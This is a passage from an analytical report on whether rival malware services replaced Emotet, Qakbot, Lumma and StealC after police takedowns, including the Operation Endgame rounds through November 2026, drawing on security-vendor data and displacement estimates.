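| February 2021 | Trickbot 3% | XMRig 3% | Qakbot 3% |
| March 2021 | Dridex 16% | IcedID 11% | Lokibot 9% |
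| May 2021 | Trickbot 8% | XMRig 3% | Formbook 3% |

Check Point's *January 2021's Most Wanted Malware* (2021) credits the police with a 14% decrease in the number of organisations affected by Emotet. This appears to refer to the fall from 7% to 6% of organisations. The police acted with less than a week of January left, so they can't have caused much of that fall.

The claim that Trickbot took over usually rests on the February ranking. Trickbot rose from third place to first while its reach fell from 4% to 3%, so it led only because Emotet had gone, like Rival A in the invented market. XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency, came second. NetSec.news, using this ranking, wrote that criminals had been "quick to switch to other botnets" and described XMRig as a loader, but it acknowledged that Trickbot had not reached Emotet's level.

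The March figures are much better evidence for replacement. Check Point's *March 2021's Most Wanted Malware* (2021) puts Dridex at 16% of organisations, up from 3% or less in February, and IcedID at 11%. Both are well above Emotet's 7% in December. Several spam campaigns, including one with a Covid-19 theme, drove the rise in IcedID. But by May, Dridex had dropped out of the top ten and IcedID was in tenth place (Check Point, 2021). One broad campaign can reach many organisations with only a few emails each, so a high percentage for one month is weak evidence of high volume.

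VMware compared the most common threats to its financial customers in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the takedown. Before the takedown, Emotet was the most common, ahead of Hancitor, Qakbot, Dridex and Valyria. Afterwards, Agent Tesla and Formbook became more prevalent. Criminals use both mainly to record keystrokes and steal data, so their rise doesn't show that anything replaced Emotet as a way to deliver other malware.

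### Total loader activity through August 2021

ESET's reports come closest to measuring total volume. They count detections of downloaders, the documents and scripts that fetch further malware. These detections fell by 32.4% from September–December 2020 to January–April 2021, and by a further 47% in May–August, according to ESET's next report (hosted by ccinfo.nl). That left them at about 36% of their late-2020 level.

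This sets an upper limit on displacement. If Emotet had accounted for every downloader that ESET detected in late 2020, which it certainly didn't, other suppliers would have replaced 36% of its volume by the summer, a displacement ratio of 0.36. If Emotet had accounted for 80%, the other suppliers would have grown from 20% to 36% of the late-2020 total, a ratio of 0.2. If its share was below 64%, the other suppliers must have shrunk as well.

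The calculation assumes that detections would have stayed at their late-2020 level without the takedown. That level was probably unusually high, because ESET recorded large spikes in Emotet's activity in September and October. But replacement could have been complete only if detections would have fallen by almost two-thirds anyway, which seems unlikely even for a botnet that took long breaks.

ESET attributes the second fall to the uninstallation in April. The timing fits, but police had controlled the machines since January and Emotet had almost vanished from ESET's data by April, so it is unclear what the uninstallation could still have stopped. The simpler explanation is that Emotet was still running for almost four weeks at the start of the January–April period, with a large spike of downloaders in January, but was not running in May–August.

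The figures for the supposed successors are mixed. ESET counts Trickbot and Qakbot as banking malware, separately from downloaders. Detections of banking malware fell by 21.5% in January–April 2021 and rose by 6.8% in May–August, which left them about 16% below their late-2020 level. Between these two periods, Trickbot grew by 108% and Qakbot shrank by 17.5%. Trickbot's growth is hard to credit to the Emotet takedown, since Trickbot was still recovering from the October 2020 action against it and would presumably have grown anyway. Most of the detections were in Japan.

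Nuspire's *Era of Remote Access* (2021) reports a similar drop, with total malware activity falling by 54.47% between the last quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021. This supports ESET's figures only loosely, because it covers all malware and the decline had begun before the end of 2020.

These counts may miss criminals who changed their method. ESET noted that ransomware gangs were also breaking in through unpatched software and by guessing passwords for remote access, and PhishLabs asked whether attackers would return to password guessing after Emotet. If they did, loader activity could stay low without any improvement for ransomware victims. By the best available measure of volume, total loader activity had not recovered seven months after the seizure.

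### Emotet's return and Trickbot's end

On 14 November 2021, nearly ten months after the seizure, Intel 471 saw Trickbot's operators command their infected machines to download and run Emotet. The gap was far longer than the minimum Arete had forecast. Check Point observed more than 140,000 Trickbot-infected machines spreading Emotet, according to Dark Reading. Check Point Research reported that by the end of the month Trickbot was the most common malware in the world and Emotet was the seventh.

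Caballero and colleagues had no example of an operator using another service to replace machines lost in a clean-up. Emotet comes close. The police operation removed it from its old machines as intended, and its operators started again with machines someone else controlled. It is not public whether they paid for these machines or received them from a partner.

Trickbot was fading by then. Its operators labelled each new version with a code to track which distribution campaign produced which infections, and researchers used the same codes to count campaigns. Intel 471 found sixteen new builds across two series of codes in November. The last builds appeared in mid to late December, and nobody had updated the list of control servers since early that month. In February 2022 Trickbot was no longer infecting new victims, though existing machines still received commands, possibly from automated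 systems.

Intel 471 thought the operators had probably phased out Trickbot in favour of Emotet and other malware, but could not confirm it. Trickbot was old, and antivirus products recognised it easily. The group had a newer tool, BazarLoader, which the security company Cybereason had linked to it in July 2020. BazarLoader also used blockchain domains, and its servers had distributed both Trickbot and Emotet during 2021. The arrest of a suspected Trickbot developer, whom South Korea extradited to the US in October 2021, may have contributed, but the group went on launching campaigns for two months after the extradition. Intel 471 also mentioned "unwanted attention" as a possible reason. If that includes the action of October 2020, the action may have helped to end Trickbot more than a year later, though without stopping its operators. Public estimates put the group at up to 400 people, and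 Intel 471 expected it to continue under another name.

Emotet remained active after Trickbot declined. It sent spam in bursts through 2022, with long pauses between them, and its last widely reported campaign was in the spring of 2023.

### Rivals, or the same circle?

The strongest reason to doubt that rivals won Emotet's customers is that the rivals had been customers themselves. All four botnets that Spamhaus named as filling the void were on the 2019 list of malware that Emotet installed. ESET describes Qakbot as a former Emotet payload that now spread through its own spam campaigns, and Recorded Future found that Trickbot relied heavily on its own spam, which affiliates often sent. To a large extent, Emotet's former customers were doing for themselves what they had paid Emotet to do.

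Ransomware groups further down the infection chain may hardly have had to change suppliers. Arete described Emotet installing IcedID and Qakbot, which could then lead to ransomware such as Egregor and ProLock. In November 2021, Recorded Future linked IcedID to Egregor and Qakbot to ProLock. These are the same pairs without Emotet as the first step, but Recorded Future didn't date the attacks, so this is only suggestive.

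Some of the work probably went to outsiders. ZLoader is the best candidate, since it sold access to other criminals, wasn't on the 2019 list, and grew in the first days after the seizure. But it had disappeared for almost a year before April 2020, so a rise over a week or two could be normal for it. Recorded Future also describes a distributor known as TR that sent phishing emails for both Qakbot and IcedID. Distributors could evidently work for more than one operator, which would make a lost employer easy to replace. Evidence of a particular customer moving from Emotet to another service would settle the question, but neither case provides it.

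The idea that the same circle moved work between its own tools is better documented. Trickbot and BazarLoader came from one group, CrowdStrike attributes Ryuk and the later Conti ransomware to the people behind Trickbot, and that group restarted Emotet with its own machines. Recorded Future notes that researchers suspected for a time that separate groups ran Emotet and Trickbot, so "circle" is safer than "gang". The circle can't explain everything, however, because Check Point connects Dridex, the leader in March 2021, with a different gang called Evil Corp, and no comparable evidence ties IcedID or Qakbot to Trickbot's operators.

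Both explanations are therefore partly right, but for different periods. In the first months after the seizure, several of Emotet's former customers, some inside the circle and some outside it, sent their own malicious email, but their combined output fell well short of the old volume. From November 2021, the circle rebuilt Emotet itself. The third explanation, open competition for Emotet's customers, has the least support. It would be easier to test after police took down Qakbot in August 2023, because Qakbot's customers had to find a new supplier while researchers were watching.

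## What replaced Qakbot after August 2023?

By 2023 three groups of criminals were making money from Qakbot. Distributors emailed it to victims, its operators ran the botnet, and ransomware gangs used the infected machines to break into companies. The operators took a share of each ransom instead of charging per machine. They received fees tied to about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. In August 2023 an FBI-led operation took down the botnet, and the distributors and gangs had to find another way to work together.

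### What the FBI removed

The FBI got into Qakbot's servers and found more than 700,000 computers that appeared to be infected, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the infected machines a program that uninstalled Qakbot. Latvian police took servers offline on 25 August to coincide with the other actions. The authorities also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, and they announced the operation on 29 August.

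It is unclear how many machines the FBI cleaned. Vumetric's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* (2023) reports 700,000 machines cleaned and 52 servers seized, but the Justice Department claimed only to have identified that many machines. On the day of the announcement, Krebs on Security (2023) put the number cleaned at "tens of thousands". The uninstaller left other malware in place, so a gang that had already installed its own tools on a machine could still use them.

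The Record's *US, European agencies dismantle Qakbot network used for ransomware and scams* reported that officials declined to say whether they had arrested anyone. Some weeks later, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, wrote that the developers were still free. It had also found signs that some distributors were still active.

The evidence was a set of Windows shortcut files disguised as invoices and payment requests, several dated 26 to 29 August. A shortcut file can record the serial number of the drive on which it was made, and these files carried the drive serial number of a machine that distributors had used for two earlier Qakbot spam campaigns. Opening a shortcut fetched Ransom Knight, ransomware that its makers offered to other criminals as a service. The archive that held the shortcut also contained a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

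Talos has only moderate confidence in this link. It published the tracing method in January 2023, and the main Qakbot distributors then began wiping these details from their files. Leaving the same number in place seven months later would be an odd mistake for them. Copies of a virtual machine can also share a drive serial number, so someone else may have obtained a copy.

If Talos is right, the distributors started sending other malware before they lost Qakbot. The Ransom Knight campaign began in early August, so it can't have been a response to the takedown. They continued it afterwards, and Talos concluded that the FBI had probably hit the servers that controlled infected machines but not those that sent the email.

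### The case for DarkGate and Pikabot

Two other pieces of malware, DarkGate and Pikabot, soon arrived in emails that looked very much like Qakbot's. DarkGate dates from 2018 and can steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and install further malware. Pikabot is a loader that first appeared in 2023. Analysts at Cofense followed one large campaign that delivered DarkGate in September and had added Pikabot by October.

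*Are DarkGate and PikaBot the new QakBot?* (Duncan, 2023) compared the DarkGate and PikaBot campaign with Qakbot spam that Cofense had recorded in May. In both, the emails posed as replies in real conversations that the criminals had stolen, and contained links with an unusual pattern that delivered malware only to selected visitors. The later campaign selected people using Google's Chrome browser in the United States. The link downloaded an archive containing a script, which fetched the malware. Duncan called this sequence nearly identical to Qakbot's, but cautioned that it was difficult to attribute the campaign directly to the same people. Vumetric's *DarkGate and Pikabot malware emerge as Qakbot's successors* (2023) reported that the criminals behind Qakbot had moved to the new malware.

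Stolen conversations are weak evidence by themselves, since Emotet's operators had used them years earlier. The matching links and scripts are stronger evidence, but a competitor could copy them. Trend Micro's *Black Basta-Affiliated Water Curupira's Pikabot Spam Campaign* provides stronger evidence still, reporting that Pikabot used the same campaign identifiers as Qakbot, codes like the ones Trickbot's operators put in their builds. A group that Trend Micro calls Water Curupira sent the Pikabot spam, and its infections led to Black Basta ransomware attacks.

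Other researchers follow a distributor called TA577. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *TA577* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, the group distributed Qakbot and Pikabot and was among the first to send Latrodectus, another loader, in 2023. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded TA577 sending Pikabot on 17 October 2023. The infection led to Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that ransomware gangs often misuse. TA577 and Water Curupira may be the same group, but neither Trend Micro nor MITRE equates them. At least one established Qakbot distributor was therefore sending Pikabot within two months of the takedown.

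### Were they already growing?

Pikabot and DarkGate, which replaced Qakbot, were both in use before the FBI takedown. Water Curupira was sending Pikabot in the first quarter of 2023, stopped at the end of June and resumed at the start of September. In the early weeks of the third quarter, which began in July, it sent DarkGate and a small amount of IcedID. Trend Micro describes DarkGate as a temporary replacement after the takedown, but by its own dates Water Curupira was already sending DarkGate before then. Cofense first reported DarkGate in July, too.

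Qakbot had gone quiet about two months before the takedown, with Cofense last reporting it towards the end of June. Black Basta seems to have paused as well, since Trend Micro reported that it returned to operations in September. The simplest explanation is that much of the chain took a summer break together, which makes it hard to judge how quickly Qakbot was replaced. A distributor who resumed work in early September with different malware would appear to have replaced Qakbot within days, but he could have planned the switch in June, or he could have intended to return to Qakbot until the takedown forced him to change.

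DarkGate's growth in 2023 had causes besides the Qakbot takedown. Its developer began offering it for rent on Russian-language criminal forums that year, according to Righi's *Common Malware Loaders*. Proofpoint, an email security company, had very rarely seen DarkGate before that summer, then saw several criminal groups start using it. One of these groups, which Proofpoint could not match to any known criminals, ran at least 20 email campaigns with DarkGate between September and November, then switched to a legitimate remote-access program. Another switched from Danabot, an infostealer, to DarkGate in September, according to Mandiant's *Opening a Can of Whoop Ads*. Danabot was still running, so the Qakbot takedown doesn't explain that group's move.

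Unit 42 saw DarkGate surge from September 2023, right after the takedown (Apostol, 2024, *DarkGate Malware Seen in 14,000+ Campaigns After FBI Thwarts Rival QBot*). Some of that surge probably came from former Qakbot distributors. But DarkGate was newly marketed and had several unrelated buyers, so it would have grown anyway, and none of these companies estimated by how much.

The evidence that Pikabot replaced Qakbot is stronger. Trend Micro recorded an increase in Pikabot campaigns in the last quarter of 2023, when Water Curupira was sending only Pikabot. The group had used Pikabot before, so the takedown seems to have turned its second option into its main one.

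### Two customers who changed supplier

There is public evidence that two Qakbot customers, both ransomware groups, moved to other services. There was no such evidence for any particular Emotet customer.

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, had dealt with more than 40 break-ins by the main users of Black Basta. Murchie, Pearson and colleagues (2024), in *UNC4393 Goes Gently into the SILENTNIGHT*, report that these attackers at first relied almost entirely on Qakbot infections from two distributors. One of the distributors switched to DarkGate, and the attackers stayed with it. By early September 2023 they were using its DarkGate infections, in at least one case taking control of a machine within hours. (The article elsewhere puts the change "several months" after the takedown, but the September date is probably better because it belongs to a specific campaign.)

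The arrangement lasted only a few months. The Black Basta attackers next took over machines infected with SilentNight, a backdoor that a different distributor spread mainly through malicious adverts. From late February 2024 they also broke in with stolen or guessed passwords. The number of victims they listed publicly then declined for several months, and Murchie and colleagues think it plausible that the attackers were struggling to find a reliable supply of access. If so, Qakbot was easy to replace at first, but a lasting replacement was much harder to find.

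Microsoft reported in December 2023 that the second customer, a group using the Cactus ransomware, had received infected machines from Qakbot's operators and turned to Danabot after the takedown (The Record, *Microsoft warns of Cactus ransomware actors using malvertising to infect victims*, 2023). Microsoft first saw the new campaign in November. The Danabot infections came from another supplier, which used adverts instead of email, so this is a clearer example of displacement than Black Basta's first move. Even so, Qakbot was never the group's only way into companies, because Cactus attackers had been exploiting flaws in remote-access equipment since March 2023.

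### Qakbot's return and its alleged leader

Qakbot came back on 11 December 2023, three and a half months after the takedown. Microsoft found a small campaign against the hospitality industry, using emails that appeared to come from an IRS employee. The Hacker News (2023) reports that the criminals had generated the malware that same day and that the version was previously unseen. Someone with the source code was evidently still developing Qakbot.

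Many observers expected the botnet to recover. Dark Reading's *Fresh Qakbot Sightings Confirm Recent Takedown Was a Temporary Setback* predicted that volumes would probably rise soon because the operators had been persistent in the past, but volumes did not rise. According to Righi, the new version had bugs, and although Qakbot was reportedly involved in attacks through a previously unknown Windows flaw in May 2024, its activity declined after 2023. Trickbot's operators had rebuilt within weeks and Emotet's within ten months. Qakbot's operators maintained the software but never regained a network comparable to the old one.

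*United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), an indictment that the Justice Department unsealed in May 2025, accuses a Moscow resident of having led the Qakbot group since 2008. It alleges that he and his partners kept attacking companies after the takedown, without a botnet. They allegedly identified a company's IT staff and administrators and signed them up for huge numbers of email subscriptions. A member of the group would then contact these employees, pose as a technician there to fix the problem, and trick them into running malicious code or handing over access.

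This method needs no stock of infected machines, so the FBI could not have stopped it with an uninstaller. It probably takes more labour per victim, but a criminal who gets a share of the ransom may accept that. The indictment lists two payments from January 2025: 19.8 bitcoin from a Black Basta attack on a Pennsylvania technology company and 9.4 bitcoin from a Cactus attack on a Maryland insurer. The largest earlier payment listed was 19.2 bitcoin in December 2022, when a bitcoin was worth far less.

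Black Basta and Cactus had turned to DarkGate and Danabot in late 2023. If the charges are true, they also kept getting access from Qakbot's leader after the takedown. Prosecutors list no specific act by Gallyamov between March 2023 and January 2025, so they don't show how soon he changed his method or how much he earned in between. Their list is also only a selection of examples, so it can't show whether his total income fell. In *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*, the Justice Department says it had seized more than $24 million in cryptocurrency from him, counting both the 2023 operation and a second seizure in April 2025. No court has tested the charges. Both ransomware groups had stopped operating by January 2026, though in *European Law Enforcement Raids Black Basta Actors' Homes* (2026), ZeroFox expects the halt to be temporary.

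### Did SocGholish, GootLoader and Raspberry Robin take over?

Rankings of loaders point to a different set of successors. Cybersecurity Help's *Three malware loaders behind 80% of intrusions, researchers find* reports that the security company ReliaQuest counted the loaders it found on its customers' networks from January to July 2023. Qakbot led with 30%, followed by SocGholish with 27% and Raspberry Robin with 23%. In Righi's follow-up a year later, SocGholish had 74%, GootLoader 16% and Raspberry Robin 7%, and Qakbot was no longer in the top three.

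Removing Qakbot from the 2023 figures and recalculating the other shares gives the ranking that would have resulted if nobody had reacted to the takedown.

| Loader | January–July 2023 | 2023 without Qakbot | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qakbot | 30% | – | not in top three |
| SocGholish | 27% | 39% | 74% |
| Raspberry Robin | 23% | 33% | 7% |
| GootLoader | 3% | 4% | 16% |

SocGholish and GootLoader rose far more than this calculation predicts, possibly because ReliaQuest counted differently in the two years. The 2023 figures include every loader it observed, and ReliaQuest's *3 Malware Loaders You Can't (Shouldn't) Ignore* (2023) reports that defenders stopped most of them early. The 2024 figures cover only critical security incidents. A loader that defenders usually catch at once would therefore have a much lower share in 2024, even if criminals used it as often as before.

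Even with identical counting, the published percentages would be consistent with very different numbers of incidents. Suppose ReliaQuest had seen 100 loader incidents in each period. SocGholish would then have grown from 27 to 74, and rivals together would have replaced all of Qakbot's 30, a displacement ratio of 1. But if SocGholish had stayed at 27, its 74% share would mean a total of only about 36 incidents. Incidents involving rivals would have fallen from 70 to about 36, a ratio of about −1.1.

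SocGholish seems to have gained little from the takedown. The Center for Internet Security's *Top 10 Malware Q4 2023* (2024), which draws on monitoring of US state and local government networks, attributes 60% of top-ten incidents to SocGholish and notes that it also led the previous quarter. Its share was again 60% in *Top 10 Malware Q2 2024* (2024). ReliaQuest had described SocGholish as very active in early 2023, when its operators were infecting the websites of large organisations. Because SocGholish was already expanding before the takedown and its share then held steady, it doesn't seem to have taken on a wave of Qakbot's customers. DarkGate did pick up one of those customers, Black Basta, but it entered this top ten only in the second quarter of 2024, after Black Basta's attackers had moved on from it.

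The three leaders' known customers also differ from Qakbot's. ReliaQuest links SocGholish to Evil Corp, the gang behind Dridex, and to Exotic Lily, a broker that sells network access to other criminals. It says Raspberry Robin delivered malware including the Clop and LockBit ransomware, and links it to Evil Corp and to a group that robs financial institutions. There is some overlap, since GootLoader has installed the REvil ransomware and REvil's criminals had also used Qakbot. But ReliaQuest does not connect any of the three with Black Basta, Qakbot's best-known customer in 2023, which Righi says moved to DarkGate.

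The leading loaders of 2024 also reach victims differently from Qakbot. SocGholish uses fake browser updates on hacked websites, GootLoader uses manipulated search results, and Raspberry Robin spread at first through USB sticks. The email conversations that Qakbot distributors had stolen would have been of little use for these methods. Access brokers could still hide some movement from Qakbot to these loaders, because a gang that buys from a broker may not know or care which loader produced the infection. Without evidence of such sales, though, the 2024 leaders are better described as survivors than as Qakbot's replacements. Police did not target SocGholish or GootLoader until 2026, whereas Pikabot, the loader most likely to have attracted Qakbot's distributors, lost its servers in May 2024.

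## Does striking many malware services at once leave less room for replacements?

Police took down Emotet and Qakbot one at a time, so their customers could turn to rival loaders that were still working. Operation Endgame is an attempt to remove that option. It began on 28 and 29 May 2024, when police from Germany and six other countries hit several malware services, according to the German Interior Ministry's *Worldwide investigation against cyber crime crowned by success* (2024). Four more large rounds followed, the latest from 9 to 11 November 2026. Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*, which reports German police figures, gives a total so far of 17 malware families and 47 arrest warrants.

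### Why hit several services together?

Suppose that five loaders each serve a fifth of the market. If police remove one, the other four can replace it by growing 25% each. If police remove four in the same week, the last one has to grow to five times its size, while its owners know that they are probably next. For any share $s$ of the market that disappears, the remaining suppliers must grow by

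$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

to replace it fully. Striking one service at a time gives up this advantage, because the first may be back before police reach the last.

This reasoning applies to competing services. The police coalition also attacks tools that criminals use together, which it calls an "assembly line". In June 2026 it hit the loader Amadey and the infostealer StealC, which customers often installed through Amadey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* quotes Steven Masada of Microsoft, which took part, as saying that disrupting several parts at once makes attacks "harder to launch, scale and recover from". That is plausible because customers then have two tools to replace, though they could still buy other loaders and infostealers.

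Another reason to strike several malware services at once is that some share servers. Microsoft found that Amadey and StealC had different developers but relied on the same infrastructure. Bitsight's *Amadey and StealC* gives four examples of internet addresses that controlled both. All four were at "bulletproof" hosts, companies that rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. One seizure at such a company can disrupt several services.

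How much the number of surviving services matters depends on what a supplier has to do to grow. Emotet's operators sold access to machines they had infected, so serving more customers took more infections. Amadey and StealC are closer to ordinary software. Bitsight found Amadey on sale for a one-time fee of about $600 and StealC for roughly $280 to $880, depending on the length of the subscription. ESET (2026) explains that customers often run their own servers and campaigns. A rival developer can therefore take them on by supplying more copies of its program, so a single surviving service might be enough to replace those taken down.

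### The five rounds

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Arrests and warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets, including SmokeLoader and Pikabot | over 100 | – | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Successors to the 2024 targets, Danabot | about 300 | 650 | 20 warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 | none announced |
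| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 | none |

Most of these figures come from the police themselves, in Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* and *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*. The 2024 server count is from the Czech site Volny, and the November 2025 domain count is from Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*.

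Even for a single round, the counts vary. Proofpoint gives 296 servers and 66 domains for Amadey and StealC in June 2026, while Bitsight, which counted active control servers, gives 182 addresses and 47 domains. Adding the 106 SocGholish servers and domains to Proofpoint's figures gives the police total of 468, so those two counts seem to describe the same action. A server count also depends on how criminals set up a service. It measures how much equipment police reached, but is weak evidence of how many customers stopped working.

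Arrests have been rare. According to Euro Security's *BKA* (2025), police identified 37 suspects in the May 2025 round and obtained warrants for 20 of them. In the November 2025 round, police arrested VenomRAT's main suspect in Greece. No arrests were announced in either 2026 round. Caballero and colleagues had argued that a malware service is easy to recreate while the people who run it are free, and the people behind most of Endgame's targets are still free.

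### Loaders after the first two rounds

The police coalition said its May 2025 round targeted "new malware variants and successor groups that re-emerged after last year's takedowns", so the round was partly a response to refilling. SmokeLoader, one of the 2024 targets, also seems to have survived in some form. Two years after the takedown, Bitsight still listed it among the loaders that deliver Amadey.

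Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes high turnover among loaders after the 2024 round of takedowns and names Latrodectus, MintsLoader and CastleLoader as gaining. Latrodectus and MintsLoader can't have arisen to fill the gap, because both existed before police acted. The distributor TA577 was sending Latrodectus in 2023, and MintsLoader emerged in early 2024. Recorded Future adds that the round also targeted Latrodectus, but it kept growing.

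CastleLoader is a better candidate because it first appeared in early 2025. Several groups with no technical overlap use it, so its makers probably rent it out. In the weeks before it appeared, someone using the name "Sparja" was asking on a criminal forum for a custom loader. Recorded Future found hints of a connection between Sparja and CastleLoader but could not confirm one. At least one buyer was therefore looking for a supplier some months after the 2024 round, though the request doesn't show that the round had caused a shortage.

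Danabot, which had supplied the Cactus ransomware group after Qakbot's takedown, also returned after the May 2025 takedowns. Daily Security Review's *DanaBot Resurfaces with New Windows Variant Six Months After Takedown* reports a new version after six months of silence. Recorded Future found about 10 to 30 active Danabot control servers at any time in the second half of 2025. Danabot ranked among the ten infostealers with the most servers in 2024 but not in 2025, so its operators had only partly rebuilt it.

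These sources identify who came back and who grew, but they don't measure total loader activity. Recorded Future counts servers and warns that comparisons between years are imperfect because it keeps adding new detections. ESET's detections made it possible to set an upper limit on displacement for Emotet. Without a similar series for the Endgame loaders, even a rough displacement ratio would be guesswork.

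### Lumma as a test case

Lumma was the most widespread infostealer of 2024. In May 2025, Microsoft, the US Department of Justice, Europol and Japan's Cybercrime Control Center acted against it, separately from that month's Endgame operation. Two companies have since published figures on Lumma and its rivals.

Recorded Future dates the action to 13 May and gives four examples of domains that Lumma used afterwards. One was active on 26 July, so Lumma was running again within 11 weeks. The real gap was probably shorter, since these are only examples. Lumma's operators had previously hidden their servers behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for a large part of the web. After the action they moved to bulletproof hosts, and by late 2025 they sometimes seemed to use only those.

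Lumma had more control servers than any other infostealer in 2025, with more than 35% of those Recorded Future detected, but this is weak evidence of recovery because the year includes more than four months before the takedown. *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t*, by SpyCloud, a security company that collects the data infostealers steal, gives stronger evidence. By SpyCloud's count, Vidar overtook Lumma as the most commonly used infostealer by November 2025, which implies that Lumma had either kept or regained first place that autumn.

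Rhadamanthys had the largest recorded gain of any rival, with its share of control servers rising from about 5% in 2024 to about 30% in 2025. Some of Lumma's customers may well have moved to it. But Recorded Future gives only yearly shares, so the growth could have started before May, and there is no figure for how fast Rhadamanthys was growing anyway.

According to Recorded Future's summary, Vidar and other infostealers partly filled the gap that Lumma left, but its figures give less support for this in Vidar's case. Vidar's share of control servers stayed roughly stable. It did have the largest share of detected control panels, the websites where customers manage their stolen data, at more than 40%. But Meduza, which led by that measure in 2024, fell from over 40% to about 5%, so Vidar may have gained partly from Meduza's decline rather than Lumma's.

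The timing of Vidar's rise is better explained by improvements to its malware than by the police operation against Lumma, although SpyCloud refers to a "Lumma-to-Vidar handoff". Customers who lost Lumma in May needed a replacement in May or June, but Vidar took the lead only after its developers released a rewritten version in October, with a new way around Chrome's protection for saved cookies. A better product would have drawn customers from Lumma even without the police operation.

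Police struck Rhadamanthys in November 2025, and its control servers declined sharply by the end of the year. Police hit StealC in June 2026. None of the five Endgame rounds targeted Vidar. Police have therefore removed one large infostealer supplier roughly every six months, which is close to the one-at-a-time approach that Endgame was supposed to replace. Nobody has yet tried taking down the leading infostealers in the same week, so the argument that simultaneous takedowns leave customers nowhere to go remains untested in the market where customers can switch most easily.

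### Had StealC recovered before the second strike?

New StealC infections were falling steeply before police acted against it. SpyCloud recorded a peak of nearly 14,000 new victims in one day in January 2026, with a weekly average of about 9,500 a day. Some of that peak may have come from Rhadamanthys customers who switched to StealC after police hit Rhadamanthys two months earlier. However, SpyCloud's published StealC data starts in January, so it can't be used to tell whether StealC was growing in November. New infections fell steeply through February and March and settled at a few hundred a day by late spring.

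SpyCloud suggests two causes. One is competition from newer infostealers, especially Vidar, and the other is bad publicity. In January, researchers at the security company CyberArk disclosed a flaw in StealC's control panel that had exposed details of one of its customers. Proofpoint and IBM found another flaw, which criminals had probably used to steal from one another before the developers fixed it in February. The two causes are hard to separate, because customers who lose confidence in a product leave more readily when good alternatives exist.

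Other evidence suggests that StealC was still active. Its developer was releasing new versions in late May, and Bitsight counted about 60 new StealC builds in a recent 30-day period. SpyCloud has only the stolen data it collects, so some of the decline could reflect customers keeping their data to themselves, though that probably would not account for a fall of more than 90%.

SpyCloud counted an average of 389 new StealC infections a day in the 30 days before the action of 24 June, and 162 a day afterwards. If infections had otherwise stayed at January's level, the action would have prevented more than 9,000 a day. If they had stayed at the average just before the action, it would have prevented 227 a day, or about 2,500 by 5 July. SpyCloud's own estimate is lower, at around 900 by 5 July, presumably because it expected StealC to keep shrinking.

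Lumma, Vidar, Rhadamanthys and RedLine, another infostealer, stayed near or above their earlier levels in SpyCloud's data after 24 June. SpyCloud reasons that a market-wide slump would have hit them too, so the police action caused StealC's last drop. That seems right, but the same data can't show whether StealC's remaining customers moved to these rivals. If the rivals were infecting 10,000 machines a day between them, absorbing all 227 of StealC's lost daily infections would have raised their total by about 2%. That increase would be too small to notice on a chart, so the displacement ratio could be 0 or 1.

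Spamhaus recorded a 30% fall in botnet control servers between January and June 2026, after two periods of growth. This is only weak evidence on this question, because almost all of that time was before the action against StealC. The two leading entries in the count were also Sliver and Cobalt Strike, which are general tools for controlling hacked machines, not loaders or infostealers.

In November police dismantled 102 StealC servers in a second action. According to German police, StealC's operators had adapted their infrastructure and put it back into operation after June. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) also describes a rebuilt network. The operators had therefore restored the service in less than five months, rather than just kept running servers that the first action missed. The new network was at least as large as the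 79 active StealC addresses that Bitsight counted in June, although the two figures come from different sources.

The available data doesn't establish whether the customers came back. SpyCloud's published data ends in July. In November police found 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims, but those came from servers behind all three targets, and the police announcement links the victim notifications to CastleRAT. (Some coverage, including Otto (2026), *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, mistakenly gives 6.4 million as the number of victims.) The 24 million logins from 384,000 machines that the Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* reported in June came from Amadey as well as StealC, so the two figures can't be used to measure StealC's decline. The evidence supports the conclusion that the service was rebuilt, but its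 size is unknown. The second strike is only days old, so its effect can't be measured yet.

### The hosts underneath

German police traced much of the new StealC network to Virtualine, a bulletproof host also known as Omegatech. Lumma had used Virtualine too, making it the kind of shared dependency that a joint strike is meant to exploit. The FBI seized Virtualine's main domain in October 2026, two weeks before the second StealC action.

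In March 2026, Virtualine began selling a protection plan under which, if police made an official request, it would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on. Within hours of the seizure, its owners wrote that they could rebrand and carry on, perhaps within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). Omegatech itself seems to have been a replacement, since the security company Silent Push had noticed servers moving there in February from Railnet, another known bulletproof host.

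German authorities describe Virtualine as shut down. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, called it disrupted instead because customers might still reach the servers (Computer Crime Research Center, *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine*, 2026). Silent Push found parts of the network reachable but poorly connected, which usually means a host is in serious trouble.

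Hosts, like malware services, can be replaced after a strike. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), written two months before the Virtualine seizure, describes newcomers taking over from the large older hosts. A more fragmented market may be harder for police to hit all at once, but it also means customers must deal with hosts that have no track record. Rebuilding can also help the police. Martin reports that Carsten Meywirth, head of the cybercrime department at Germany's federal police, said after the November action that anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue".

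### SocGholish, Amadey, Gootloader and CastleRAT

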